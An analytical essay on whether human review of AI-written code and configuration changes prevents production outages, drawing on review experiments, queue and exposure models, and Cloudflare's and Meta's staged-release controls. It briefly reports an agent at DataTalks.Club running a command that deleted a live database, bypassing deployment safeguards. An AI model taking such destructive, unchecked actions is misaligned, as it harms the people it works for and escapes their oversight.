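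A survey of engineering leaders seems to give a much worse picture. Undo, which sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 of them at large American and British firms in July and August 2026. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% said their organisation had suffered a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.

That figure counts firms with at least one incident, so it depends heavily on how many changes each firm made. Suppose a firm deploys 100 AI-written changes in six months, and each has a 1.6% chance of causing an incident, the rate the FCA found for changes in 2019, before these tools existed. The chance of at least one incident is then 80% (1 − 0.984¹⁰⁰), and large firms deploy far more than 100 changes in that time. The survey therefore doesn't show whether AI-written changes fail more often than human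 ones. Undo also benefits if managers worry about bugs, and the leaders had to judge for themselves whether AI caused the incidents.

Two of its other findings are more useful, even as rough estimates. The leaders' answers imply that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it. Premise 2 has an exception for reviewers who remember the deployed state, but fewer engineers will have that knowledge if they no longer write the code or study it closely. In addition, 93% said that an AI hallucination (a confident false statement) had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem's cause. A wrong diagnosis during an outage lengthens the reversal time, which review before deployment does not shorten.

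### Approval of single commands

The 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for permission requests, like the change advisory boards' rate of over 90%, doesn't show whether reviewers catch the harmful ones. If one command in 100 is harmful, a user who approves 97% of commands could be refusing every harmful one and two harmless ones in every 100, or refusing at random and stopping only 3% of the harmful ones.

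Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of plans, but someone may reject a plan because they have changed their mind or prefer another design, without having found a fault. Anthropic said it replaced the prompts because of approval fatigue, which suggests that at least some users had stopped reading closely. To measure how much protection the prompts gave, the company would need to know which commands were harmful and report the approval rate for those alone.

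## Experiments on what reviewers notice

To count the faults that reviewers miss, researchers plant faults in code, ask developers to review it, and record who finds them.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 people, most of them software developers, a change of about 140 lines to review in a program that manages employees' holidays. Each person's copy contained one of two security flaws, both caused by a failure to check what a user had entered. One let an attacker insert database commands into an employee number, a textbook attack called SQL injection. The other let a user gain by entering a negative amount. Of the 80 people given the SQL injection flaw, 52 (65%) found it, compared with 14 of the 66 (21%) given the other flaw. The odds of finding the flaw (the number who found it divided by the number who missed it)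 were about seven times as high for SQL injection.

The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was or where, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 of 28 found the SQL injection, but only 7 of 52 found the negative amount. In all, 60 people missed a vulnerability even after the warning.

### Instructions, order and size

Three more experiments compared how well people found the same kinds of fault under different conditions.

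In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code wrote unencrypted passwords to an error log and protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. One group got no special instruction. A second was told that the researchers were interested in security issues, and two more were told the same and got a security checklist.

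In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues had 106 people review five short files. The first and last files each contained a different bug, and about half of the participants saw those two files swapped.

In *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019), 50 people, nearly all professional developers, reviewed a change of 31 lines and then two of 233 and 490 lines. The changes came from an open-source text editor that none of the reviewers had worked on. The small change and one of the large ones contained the same type of fault, two inputs in the wrong order.

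| Experiment | Planted fault | Found in the easier condition | Found in the harder condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | Passwords in the error log | Told to look for security issues: 19 of 41 (46%) | No special instruction: 1 of 33 (3%) |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | MD5 | Told to look for security issues: 25 of 41 (61%) | No special instruction: 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Fregnan and colleagues | Boundary value left unchecked | File shown first: 34 of 56 (61%) | File shown last: 18 of 50 (36%) |
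| Fregnan and colleagues | Missing "break" command | File shown first: 26 of 50 (52%) | File shown last: 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Baum and colleagues | Inputs in the wrong order | Small change: 38 of 50 (76%) | Large change, reviewed first of the two: 9 of 25 (36%) |

The instruction to look for security issues had the largest effect. Across the three groups that received it, the odds of finding a flaw were about eight times as high as without it. The instruction did not name either flaw or its location, so most of those who benefited must have been able to recognise the problem but would otherwise have looked for something else. One participant who missed the logged passwords admitted concentrating on "code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". When an approval step does not specify what to check, reviewers check what they habitually look for.

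The checklists did not measurably improve on the instruction, even when the researchers cut the list to seven items that suited the code. However, Pavlína Wurzel Gonçalves of the University of Zurich found that checklists made the search for errors more efficient, according to the Swiss research magazine Horizons. The results are compatible, since a checklist may help people who have no other guidance and add little once they know what kind of fault to look for.

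Telling reviewers to look for one kind of fault may not help them find others. In their 2021 experiment, Braz and colleagues also planted an ordinary bug, which about half of the participants missed. In the second review, after a warning about a vulnerability, nobody reported the bug, though some may have noticed it and thought it irrelevant. An organisation that tells reviewers what to look for therefore has to know which faults matter most.

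The effect of position was less consistent. When the file with the unchecked boundary value came last, the odds of finding the bug were 64% lower (p = 0.011). The difference for the missing "break" could have been due to chance (p = 0.346). Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, yet nearly three quarters thought position had not affected whether they found the boundary bug. Fregnan and colleagues also found that later files receive fewer comments on GitHub, but *Does Order Matter?* (2026) warns that review activity is not the same as review effectiveness.

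People found a much smaller share of all the faults in the large changes (35%) than in the small one (59%). The small change always came first, so tiredness may have contributed, but the result for the swapped inputs was much the same in the first and second large reviews. The results exclude another 37 people who gave up during the large reviews.

Large AI-written changes are therefore likely to be harder to review well, but this matters only where AI makes changes much larger. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, lines of code rose only slightly faster than pull requests, so the average request grew by about 6%, far less than the difference between 31 lines and several hundred.

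### Faults that require putting facts together

The results closest to premise 2 concern what Baum and colleagues call delocalized defects. People can find these defects only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. The swapped inputs are an example, because a reviewer has to compare the line that uses a function with the line that defines it.

The researchers measured working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, by asking participants to remember letters while doing arithmetic. People with higher scores tended to find more delocalized defects (a correlation of 0.24, where 1 would be perfect). For other defects the correlation was near zero. Time spent reviewing was a stronger predictor than working memory, so people with lower scores may be able to partly compensate by reviewing for longer.

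In one large change, people found 21% of the delocalized defects and 41% of the others. In the other large change, they found 35% of each kind. So the evidence that delocalized defects are harder to find is mixed. In this experiment, the displayed code also contained all the necessary facts, whereas the shop's reviewer would have had to combine the new connection limit with two facts that were not in the diff.

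### Whether the AI label changes what people find

Later experiments tested whether people review code differently if they believe AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners reviewing human-written code. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of an AI tool and showed the same passages to other participants without the label. With the label, people fixed their eyes on the code for longer, by up to 60% for more complex passages. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, did not change. The code contained planted faults, but the researchers chose not to measure who found them.

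*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) measured how well people checked and repaired faulty code written by AI. Those who knew that AI had written the code did better. They also used search features more often (4.6 times versus 2.8), although that difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.078).

In the largest experiment, telling reviewers whether an author had used AI had no detectable effect on their ratings of the code or its author, or on how many comments they left. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code, each with a randomly assigned note saying whether the author had used AI. Some engineers may not have noticed the note, and nearly all used AI to write code themselves,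 so the result may not hold elsewhere. Three of the four pieces contained planted bugs, but the paper compares ratings and comments, not the number of bugs found.

The same engineers gave identical code higher ratings for quality, readability and security when its author was described as senior. If a senior engineer submits an AI agent's work after a quick look, a colleague may likewise rate the code more highly because of the engineer's seniority, even though the agent wrote it.

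Experiments on whether people accept code labelled as AI-written have had mixed results. *Plausible Is Not Enough* cites two earlier studies, one that found slightly lower acceptance of changes labelled as machine-written and one that found no clear effect. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two security fixes for each of four real flaws. AI had written all the fixes, but after each choice the researchers told participants that a person had written one of the two. Some participants then switched to the supposedly human fix, but most ignored the information.

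Participants also preferred fixes with a clear explanation of how they removed the flaw. This may be sensible, since clear explanations make code easier to check, but a bad fix can also come with a fluent explanation. None of these experiments varied the explanation while keeping the code the same, so they can't show whether a good explanation leads reviewers to miss faults. At DataTalks.Club, a person accepted a command that an agent had called "cleaner and simpler", but that is a single case.

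Taken together, the experiments give no sign that an AI label makes reviewers careless. If anything, some people look longer or search more.

### When an AI reviewer goes first

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. In code review, a reviewer might accept a false comment from an AI system, or assume that code is sound because the system did not comment on it. A developer quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that colleagues would make the second mistake and think "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

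In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied 72 reviews of short programs by 29 developers. The developers worked alone in a third of the reviews. In another third, they started from a review by GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. They found a median of 50% of the planted issues in both cases.

GPT-4's reviews had already listed 42% of those issues on average. If the developers who started from these reviews kept all the listed issues, they found only about one in seven of the rest (8 of the remaining 58 percentage points), whereas people working alone found half of all the issues. The comparison is rough because it mixes an average with a median, and the issues GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people too. But the developers' comments suggest the same thing. Those who worked alone commented on 484 different lines in total, while those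 who started from GPT-4's review commented on 371, mostly near the places it had pointed out.

Developers with GPT-4's help took about as long as those without it, partly because they checked its comments against the code. They also dropped some of the comments. Believing all of GPT-4's comments was therefore a smaller danger in this experiment than searching less in the places it had not mentioned. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI review only after they have submitted their own comments.

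An earlier experiment with comments from a human reviewer found no such narrowing. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, expected a comment about one bug to make people overlook other types of bug. According to Fregnan and colleagues' summary, it didn't, and it reminded people of a type of bug they don't usually look for. One possible explanation for the difference is that a long AI review looks complete, while a single comment obviously leaves more to check.

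The evidence from GPT-4 is weak. With 24 reviews in each condition, the data are consistent with GPT-4's help doing anything from halving to doubling the odds of finding a planted issue. Most of the planted issues were untidy or poorly documented code, not bugs. Current AI reviewers may also find far more than GPT-4 did. If one found 90% of faults and people found only a seventh of the rest, together they would still find 91%, well above the 50% that people found alone. Yet *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) relies on a controlled study with the same findings when it warns against trusting AI reviews too much.

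Other warnings about automation bias in code review are predictions. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* describes how a developer might accept an AI-written description that links a change to the wrong issue, which would then mislead later reviewers, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. Researchers have studied automation bias for much longer in aviation and medicine. Those studies are a good reason to look for the effect in code review, but we can't reliably estimate its size from them, because a reviewer can usually run a test or ask the author, while a pilot may have only seconds to decide whether an instrument is right.

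### From the laboratory to production

In most of these experiments, the screen showed everything a person needed to find the fault. Baum and colleagues note that participants could not see other parts of the program and did not need them. The detection rates therefore measure attention to a diff, and probably overstate how often reviewers catch faults that depend on the state of the deployed system.

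Faults were also unusually common. The large changes in that experiment contained nine or ten each, and one participant wrote, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". People who keep finding faults have more reason to keep looking than a reviewer who has approved harmless changes for a month.

Other differences could make real reviewers better than the participants, who lacked a team's knowledge of its own system, could not ask the author questions and had little at stake. The comparisons between conditions are therefore safer to apply to real organisations than the rates themselves. A clear instruction quite likely helps professionals at work, but there is no reason to expect their detection rate to be exactly 46%.

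### An experiment that would test premise 2

The most direct test would be to give people the same infrastructure change with and without information about the running system. Researchers could use the shop's change and prepare two versions of the shop, with identical diffs, that differ only in how many connections the database accepts. The servers can request at most 40,000 connections, so the new limit causes an outage if the database accepts 25,000 but is harmless if it accepts 50,000.

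The researchers would assign engineers at random to one of three groups, which would see:

- the diff alone
- the diff and an instruction to check that the systems it affects have enough capacity
- the diff, the instruction and live figures, including the number of servers and the database's limit

Each engineer could approve the change, reject it or ask for more information. Nobody outside the shop could tell the two versions apart from the diff alone, so the first group should approve both equally often. The value of the live figures would be how much they widen the gap between approval rates for the harmless and harmful versions. If only rejections of the harmful version counted, engineers who reject everything would score well.

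The second group is necessary because showing reviewers the database's limit also prompts them to think about capacity, and in the 2022 experiment an instruction alone greatly improved detection. If the second group often asked for the limit, a prompt and a way to look things up might work nearly as well as a new display. The researchers should also mix in unrelated changes and show the same set of figures with every change, so that the choice of figures doesn't reveal the problem.

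To test the exception to premise 2, a company would have to run the experiment with engineers who know the system. If they caught the fault from the diff alone, they would be filling in what the diff omits from memory. The researchers could also label half of the changes as AI-written and add an agent's confident explanation to some of them. *Plausible Is Not Enough* proposes a similar study, which would compare labels alone with evidence about the project and measure fault detection among other outcomes.

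Such a study can be small if the effect is large. If 20% of one group and 50% of another caught the fault, about 40 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference between 40% and 50% would take nearly 400 per group.

If engineers with the live figures caught most of the harmful changes, tools that show reviewers a change's likely effects would be a promising remedy. If these engineers still approved many harmful changes, attention or judgement would be part of the problem, as well as missing information. A company could test attention more realistically by adding harmful changes to its engineers' normal review queue, locked so that they can't be deployed, much as firms send their own staff fake phishing emails.

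## Calculating the effects of fast propagation and more approvals

Experiments can estimate the share of faults that reviewers miss. The harm also depends on how far each fault spreads, how long it lasts and how many changes people approve. Two simple models combine these factors. Their inputs are illustrative, so the ratios between the results matter more than the results themselves.

### Exposure from one faulty change

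The first model measures harm in whole-network minutes, the share of systems affected multiplied by time. If half the systems fail for ten minutes, the exposure is 5. The model assumes that:

- the change spreads evenly to all systems in 1 minute
- each system fails completely when the change reaches it, and doesn't affect the others
- engineers notice at minute 5 and restore every system at minute 35

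During the first minute, half the systems are down on average, which adds 0.5 to the exposure. All of them are down for the next 34 minutes, bringing the total to 34.5. If the release stops at 1% of systems and the other times stay the same, the exposure is a hundredth of that, or 0.345. Automatic reversal by minute 7 reduces it further.

| Systems that receive the change | Reversal | Exposure (whole-network minutes) |
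|---|---|---|
| All | Minute 35 | 34.5 |
| All | Minute 7 | 6.5 |
| 1% | Minute 35 | 0.35 |
| 1% | Minute 7 | 0.07 |

Slowing a rollout helps much less if nobody halts it. If the change took an hour to reach all systems and the rollout continued until minute 35, the exposure would be 10.2. If engineers halted the rollout when they noticed the fault at minute 5, the exposure would be 2.7.

Google's *Canarying Releases* includes a similar calculation for a release that fails 20% of requests. If 5% of traffic goes to the new version, 1% of all requests fail. Google also assumes that detection and reversal take as long in a small release as in a full one. That may be optimistic, because the errors barely change the overall error rate, so engineers have to measure the new version separately to see them. But the limit would still reduce exposure even if detection were far slower, because a fault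 confined to 1% of systems would have to last more than two days to cause an exposure of 34.5.

### A fault that appears after full release

Suppose instead that the fault appears only under evening load. In the morning the company releases the change to 1% of systems for an hour, then to 10% for an hour, then to all of them. The health gate detects no fault. That evening every system fails at once, and engineers reverse the change 35 minutes later. The exposure is 35, the same as if the company had released the change everywhere at once that morning.

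*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that most catastrophic problems in Microsoft's Azure cloud appeared within an hour of a rollout, but it also describes a fault that took more than 32 hours to detect. Latent faults can also be unusually harmful. *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2016) examined configuration problems reported by a large storage company's customers. Errors that stayed hidden when the system started accounted for 47.6% of the problems but 75% of the high-severity ones, and they took longer to diagnose. In the web program Squid, a wrong file path had no effect until the program reorganised its logs. It then caused more than seven hours of downtime and took 48 hours to diagnose.

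Even a small share of latent faults greatly reduces the average benefit of staging. If 10% of harmful changes are latent, holding each release at 1% until any immediate fault has appeared lowers the average exposure ninefold, from about 34.5 to 3.8 (0.1 × 35 + 0.9 × 0.345). If none were latent, the reduction would be a hundredfold.

### Expected harm from many changes

The second model covers all the changes an organisation makes in a year:

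Expected harm = N × p × (1 − c) × E

Here N is the number of changes, p is the share that are harmful, c is the share of harmful changes that reviewers catch, and E is the average exposure from each one they miss. The formula assumes that a harmful change causes no harm if reviewers catch it, and that no other check comes between approval and release.

This calculation closely resembles one that Google engineers use to rank risks to customers' services. In *Know thy enemy*, Brown multiplies the time needed to detect and repair a failure by the number of failures a year and the share of users affected. Brown warns against treating the result as precise and recommends aiming for inputs within an order of magnitude of the true values.

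Suppose a company makes 16 changes on each of 250 working days, or 4,000 a year. One in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers catch half of those, and each one they miss has an exposure of 34.5 whole-network minutes. The expected harm is 4,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 34.5 = 69 whole-network minutes a year. Tripling the number of changes would triple the harm to 207 minutes if nothing else changed. It would stay at 69 if reviewers caught 83% of harmful changes instead of 50%, or if the average exposure fell to 11.5 minutes.

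*The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a service that aims to be available 99.99% of the time, which allows 53 minutes of downtime a year. Failures in other services it depends on use up 26 of those minutes, leaving 27 for its own faults. One change with an exposure of 34.5 would exceed the 27 minutes. If releases were held at 1% of systems, the service could have 78 faulty changes a year without exceeding them, provided none were latent.

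### The review queue

More changes can also reduce the share of faults that reviewers catch. Suppose eight reviewers each have one hour a day, or 480 minutes in total, and a careful review takes 20 minutes. Sixteen changes a day need 320 minutes, but 48 need 960. If the reviewers get no more time, they can either cut each review to 10 minutes or keep to 20 minutes, finish 24 changes a day and let the backlog grow by 24 a day.

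Delays grow well before the reviewers run out of time. The simplest formula for a queue is:

W = 1/(μ − λ)

W is the average time from submission to approval in working days, λ is the average number of changes submitted per day, and μ is the number the team could review per day if it always had work waiting. The formula assumes that changes arrive at random, that review times vary randomly (following an exponential distribution), and that one reviewer at a time works through a single queue. The last assumption holds if the eight reviewers take turns over an eight-hour day.

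With μ = 24 and an eight-hour working day, approval takes an average of one hour when 16 changes arrive daily and four hours when 22 arrive. Approval takes four times as long with 37.5% more changes, even though the team still has enough time to review everything, because changes sometimes arrive in bunches and a busy team has little spare time to catch up. At 24 or more changes a day, the formula no longer applies because the queue has no stable average length.

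At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, pull requests rose by about as much, but approval took only 56.1% longer. This may be because the firms added review labour, which the formula holds fixed, or had more spare capacity to begin with. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the share of Meta's changes reviewed within 24 hours has declined while the number and size of changes have grown.

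To estimate the cost of shorter reviews, one needs a link between time and detection. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, assume that each extra minute of review removes less risk than the one before:

m(r) = m∞ + (m₀ − m∞)e^(−κr)

In this formula, m(r) is the chance that an undetected error remains after a review of length r. It starts at m₀ and falls towards m∞, the risk that no amount of review can remove. The larger κ (kappa) is, the faster the reviewer finds errors. If m∞ is zero and a 20-minute review catches half of the harmful changes, a 10-minute review catches 29% (1 − √0.5). Tripling the number of changes would then multiply the expected harm by 3 if reviews stayed at 20 minutes, and by 4.2 if they were cut to 10.

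Reviewers who skim may be short of time rather than lazy. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, each minute spent on one AI draft delays every other task in the queue, so a reviewer who weighs these delays checks only drafts whose apparent risk exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises as the queue gets longer. In one of their worked examples, risky drafts become more common and the threshold rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%. The reviewer then leaves more risky drafts unchecked just when there are more of them. The same people later have to repair the errors they missed, which leaves them even less time.

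### Better review or smaller exposure

The table applies these figures to the company with one harmful change in 1,000, assuming that none of the faults is latent.

| Changes a year | Share of harmful changes caught | Harm if released everywhere (whole-network minutes) | Harm if held at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 50% | 69 | 0.7 |
| 12,000 | 50% | 207 | 2.1 |
| 12,000 | 29% | 293 | 2.9 |

Even with three times as many changes and hurried reviews, the company that limits its releases has less than a twentieth of the original harm.

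Cutting average exposure a hundredfold reduces expected harm as much as raising the share of faults caught from 0 to 99%. Reviewers who already catch half would have to catch 99.5% to get the same reduction. If each 20 minutes of review halves the number of missed faults, reaching 99.5% takes about two and a half hours per change. Sixteen changes a day would then need about 41 hours of review, but the team has only eight hours. For faults that depend on the deployed state, the miss rate m∞ may stay well above zero however long reviewers study the diff, so they might never reach 99.5%.

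Real improvements in review are worth having, but their effect is smaller. In the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, telling reviewers to look for security issues raised detection of one flaw from 21% to 61%. An equal improvement across all harmful changes would roughly halve the expected harm, because the share missed would fall from 79% to 39%.

Latent faults narrow the gap between the two remedies. If they make up 10% of harmful changes, staging releases has the same effect as raising the share caught in review from 0 to 89%. Review can narrow the gap further by removing faults that staging would have contained anyway. If reviewers catch half of the ordinary faults and none of the latent ones, they miss 45 ordinary and 10 latent faults in every 100 harmful changes. The latent share rises to 18%, and the benefit of staging falls from ninefold to about fivefold.

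### Where the models break

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

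If those comments had been catching many serious faults, the revert rate would probably have risen, but it stayed flat. AI may have introduced fewer faults, or the company's AI reviewers, which covered about 84% of requests by the end, may have caught what people no longer did. Human comments may also have seldom concerned serious faults. The flat rate still fits the formula's main prediction, because three times as many requests at the same revert rate means about three times as many reverts. He and colleagues' data can't show whether outages followed the same pattern.

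It is hard to tell a fall in c from a fall in p. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in the AIDev dataset. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. The researchers suspect habituation, partly because a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. But the agents were improving during those months, and people comment less on code they approve. Less careful review would raise the expected harm, while better code would lower it.

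The formula gives an average, and some years can be much worse. In the example with 4,000 changes, four are harmful and reviewers miss two on average. If each miss is independent, reviewers miss all four in one year out of 16 on average. If the four contain the same mistake and reviewers either recognise it or don't, they miss all four in half of all years, although the average is still two. An AI system that repeats a plausible error in many changes could produce this pattern. Correlation also makes additional reviewers less useful. Two reviewers who each catch half of all faults together catch 75% if their misses are independent, but only 50% if they miss the same faults. Treynor and colleagues make the same point about backup copies of data, whose failures are never completely uncorrelated.

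Harm is also not proportional to time, although the model counts every minute of a system's failure equally. Many people won't notice an interruption of a few seconds. A failure of every system for 35 minutes has about the same exposure as a failure of 1% of systems for 58 hours. In the second case, a few customers lose more than two days of service, but they may be able to switch to a provider or region that still works. In a worldwide failure, the alternatives may be down too.

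Some harm continues after engineers have fixed the cause. In February 2017, a failure in Google's login system caused 32,000 home network devices to reset themselves to factory settings, according to Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*. Restoring the login system could not by itself restore the owners' settings. This kind of harm depends on how many systems a change reaches, so limiting a release to 1% still helps, but reversing it at minute 7 instead of minute 35 may not. A change that deletes a company's only live database, as happened at DataTalks.Club, cannot be tried on 1% first, so a reviewer who stops the command is worth much more than the hundredfold comparison suggests.

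Finally, better AI may lower the share of changes that are harmful. If the number of changes tripled, that share would have to fall by two thirds to offset the increase, or by about 76% if reviewers also spent half as long on each change. This is quite possible, given how fast AI coding systems have improved. But reviewers find it harder to stay alert for rare faults. If one in 1,000 changes is harmful, a reviewer who reads two each working day will see a harmful one about every two years.

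## Controls that limit and reverse a faulty change

The calculations above assume that a company can hold a release at 1% of its systems and reverse it within minutes. Several controls that act after approval make this possible. They work the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote the change, if it goes through the company's deployment tools. An agent that runs a command directly on a live system, as at DataTalks.Club, bypasses most of them.

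### How a staged release decides whether to continue

At Meta, every code and configuration change must pass an automatic health gate called the Service Health Checker. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes releases that run roughly as follows.

1. The release tools install the new version on a test system that receives copies of real traffic. Simple services may skip this step.
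2. The tools install it on a few live machines or in one small region.
3. They wait for a set period, the "bake time", while those machines handle real requests.
4. The gate compares error rates, crashes and other measurements from those machines with measurements from similar machines that still run the old version.
5. If the results are acceptable, the tools move on to a larger group and repeat the process. If not, most of Meta's release systems restore the old version automatically, and some pause and call an engineer.

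The comparison in step 4 is necessary because normal values vary. If errors always rise in the evening, a fixed limit strict enough to catch a small fault in the morning would stop harmless releases every night. The evening rise affects both groups, so a difference between them points to the change.

A small first group limits the harm but gives the gate little to measure. Suppose one request in 1,000 normally fails and the group handles 1,000 requests during the wait. A fault that doubles the error rate would cause two errors on average, but even without the fault, two or more errors would occur about 26% of the time. With 100,000 requests, the fault would be obvious because there would be about 200 errors instead of 100. Meta therefore lets teams skip some checks in the smallest groups. Early stages catch subtle faults poorly but work well for a change that crashes every machine it reaches,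 since that failure is clear without statistics.

Automatic reversal shortens the time between the first errors and the repair. Cloudflare's software releases use a gate that restores the old version if a service gets worse where the new code is running, before anyone has worked out which service is at fault. *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, gives the example of a service that should return server errors for less than 0.1% of requests, measured over ten minutes. Cloudflare also runs the gate on measurements from past incidents to see how quickly it would have reacted.

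Staged release and automatic reversal therefore address faults that appear soon after a change arrives and that affect something the gate measures.

### Keeping one failure from becoming many

In the shop example, a staged release would have revealed the fault late, because all 400 servers shared one database. Suppose the shop had instead built 20 separate groups, each with 20 servers and a database that accepts 1,250 connections. The old limit of 50 connections per server would allow each group 1,000 connections, and the new limit of 100 would allow 2,000. If the shop changed one whole group first, that group's database would begin refusing connections in the evening, and the other 95% of customers would be unaffected.

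Separate groups limit failures that would otherwise spread through a shared system. They cost more, since 20 small databases need more spare capacity and maintenance than one large one. They also have to be fully separate, because if all 20 use the same login service, its failure still affects everyone.

Another control is to validate data at the point of use, so that a program checks what it reads even when the data come from the company's own systems. This addresses malformed or unexpected data, such as CrowdStrike's file with one field too many. It wouldn't have helped the shop, because 100 is a valid number of connections.

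A program that rejects new data needs a fallback, usually the last configuration that worked. Microsoft has strengthened this control in Azure Front Door, its service for delivering websites and applications. ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025) reports that a configuration change in October 2025 stopped Front Door servers around the world from loading properly. Microsoft responded by adding release stages with longer waits and earlier detection of crashes, which suggests that the original stages ended before the damage was visible. It also planned to load new configurations in a separate, sacrificial process on each server, which it calls "Food Taster". If a bad configuration still gets through, the servers are meant to continue with the last good one.

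Falling back to stored settings sooner can also shorten an outage. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes an incident in which gateways linking customers' own networks to Azure restarted during an update. The system marked them healthy before they had recovered their routing settings, so the update moved on to the backup gateways, and some customers lost both. The gateways tried to fetch their settings for about 30 minutes before they applied their stored copies, which restored the connection.

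Finally, engineers need emergency access that does not depend on the failed service. Cloudflare reports that in both of its 2025 outages, its security systems kept staff from tools they needed for the repair. In November, customers who weren't already logged in couldn't reach their settings either, because the login page used a Cloudflare product that was down. Microsoft had a similar problem in October 2025, when its administration portal depended on Front Door, the service that had failed. InfoQ (2025) reports that Microsoft moved the portal off Front Door at 17:26 UTC and blocked further configuration changes four minutes later, before it began restoring the last good configuration.

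Emergency access is risky because it can let people bypass approval and health gates. A company has to prevent it from becoming a routine shortcut while keeping it easy to use during an outage.

### What Cloudflare built

Cloudflare's repair programme, Code Orange, ran from the end of 2025 to the spring of 2026 and included all of these controls. Cloudflare already released software in stages, starting with its own employees' traffic, and a new tool called Snapstone releases configuration the same way.

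A team first defines a unit of configuration, which might be a data file, like the one in the November outage, or a single on/off setting, like the one in December. Snapstone packages each change to that unit and releases it in steps. It monitors the network's health during the release and restores the earlier version if something goes wrong. Cloudflare says that teams could do this before, but that it took each of them so much work that few did it consistently.

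Snapstone protects only the configuration that teams have added to it. In its December plan, Cloudflare promised controlled releases for any configuration change. When it finished the work, it said that internal changes no longer reach the whole network instantly "in most cases". It also describes adding a type of configuration to Snapstone after a risk review or experience has shown it to be dangerous. Before the November outage, Cloudflare might not have considered database permissions dangerous enough to add.

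Cloudflare also changed its programs so that when they cannot read new data, they keep the old configuration where possible, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If there is no usable old version, each program either "fails open", carrying on without the missing function, or "fails closed", refusing the traffic. Bot detection fails open, so websites stay up but some bots get in. A program that controls access to medical records should presumably fail closed. A bot detector running on last week's data gradually misses more of the new attacks, so somebody has to find out when a program has rejected an update.

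The company has also begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. In the system that runs customers' own programs, one copy serves only customers on free plans and receives changes first. Updates reach the least critical groups quickly and often, and the most critical ones more slowly. This puts most of the risk on free customers, which makes commercial sense. But releasing to them first won't reveal a fault in a feature they don't use. The December outage affected only customers with a particular combination of proxy and security rules. If few free customers had that combination, a release to them would have looked healthy.

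Before the programme, Cloudflare gave emergency access to only a handful of people, who had few tools. It now has backup ways to log in to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in a drill on 7 April 2026.

Cloudflare has built these controls, but its statement that the 2025 outages would now stay small is a prediction. The company says that if the November change happened again, its systems would detect it after it had affected only a small percentage of traffic. This is plausible, because the oversized file caused failures as soon as a proxy loaded it, and the proxy would now keep the old file anyway. However, Cloudflare produced a new bot file every five minutes. If each release step takes ten minutes, either the files go out less often or several are in progress at once, which makes it harder to tell which one is bad. Cloudflare doesn't explain how it handles this.

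There is little evidence yet on whether the prediction is right. In August 2026, Cloudflare's list of postmortems included no outage after the programme ended, but it also omitted a February outage, so the list is weak evidence that there were none.

### The outage of 20 February 2026

The February outage arose from Code Orange itself. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to other networks so that traffic for those addresses goes to Cloudflare. Staff removed blocks of these addresses by hand when customers wanted them removed. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, call such manual steps risky because they are so close to live systems. Engineers therefore wrote a clean-up task to regularly look up and delete the blocks awaiting removal.

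1. The task asked Cloudflare's address service for a list of blocks. It included the flag `pending_delete` in its request but gave the flag no value.
2. The service checked whether the flag had a value, found none and returned every customer's blocks.
3. The task treated the whole list as awaiting deletion. It began deleting the blocks, along with the records that connect them to Cloudflare's products.
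4. Each deletion took effect across the network at once, because any change to the address database does.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February, 21:53 | Engineers merge the code |
| 20 February, 17:46 | The release containing the task finishes |
| 17:56 | The task starts deleting blocks |
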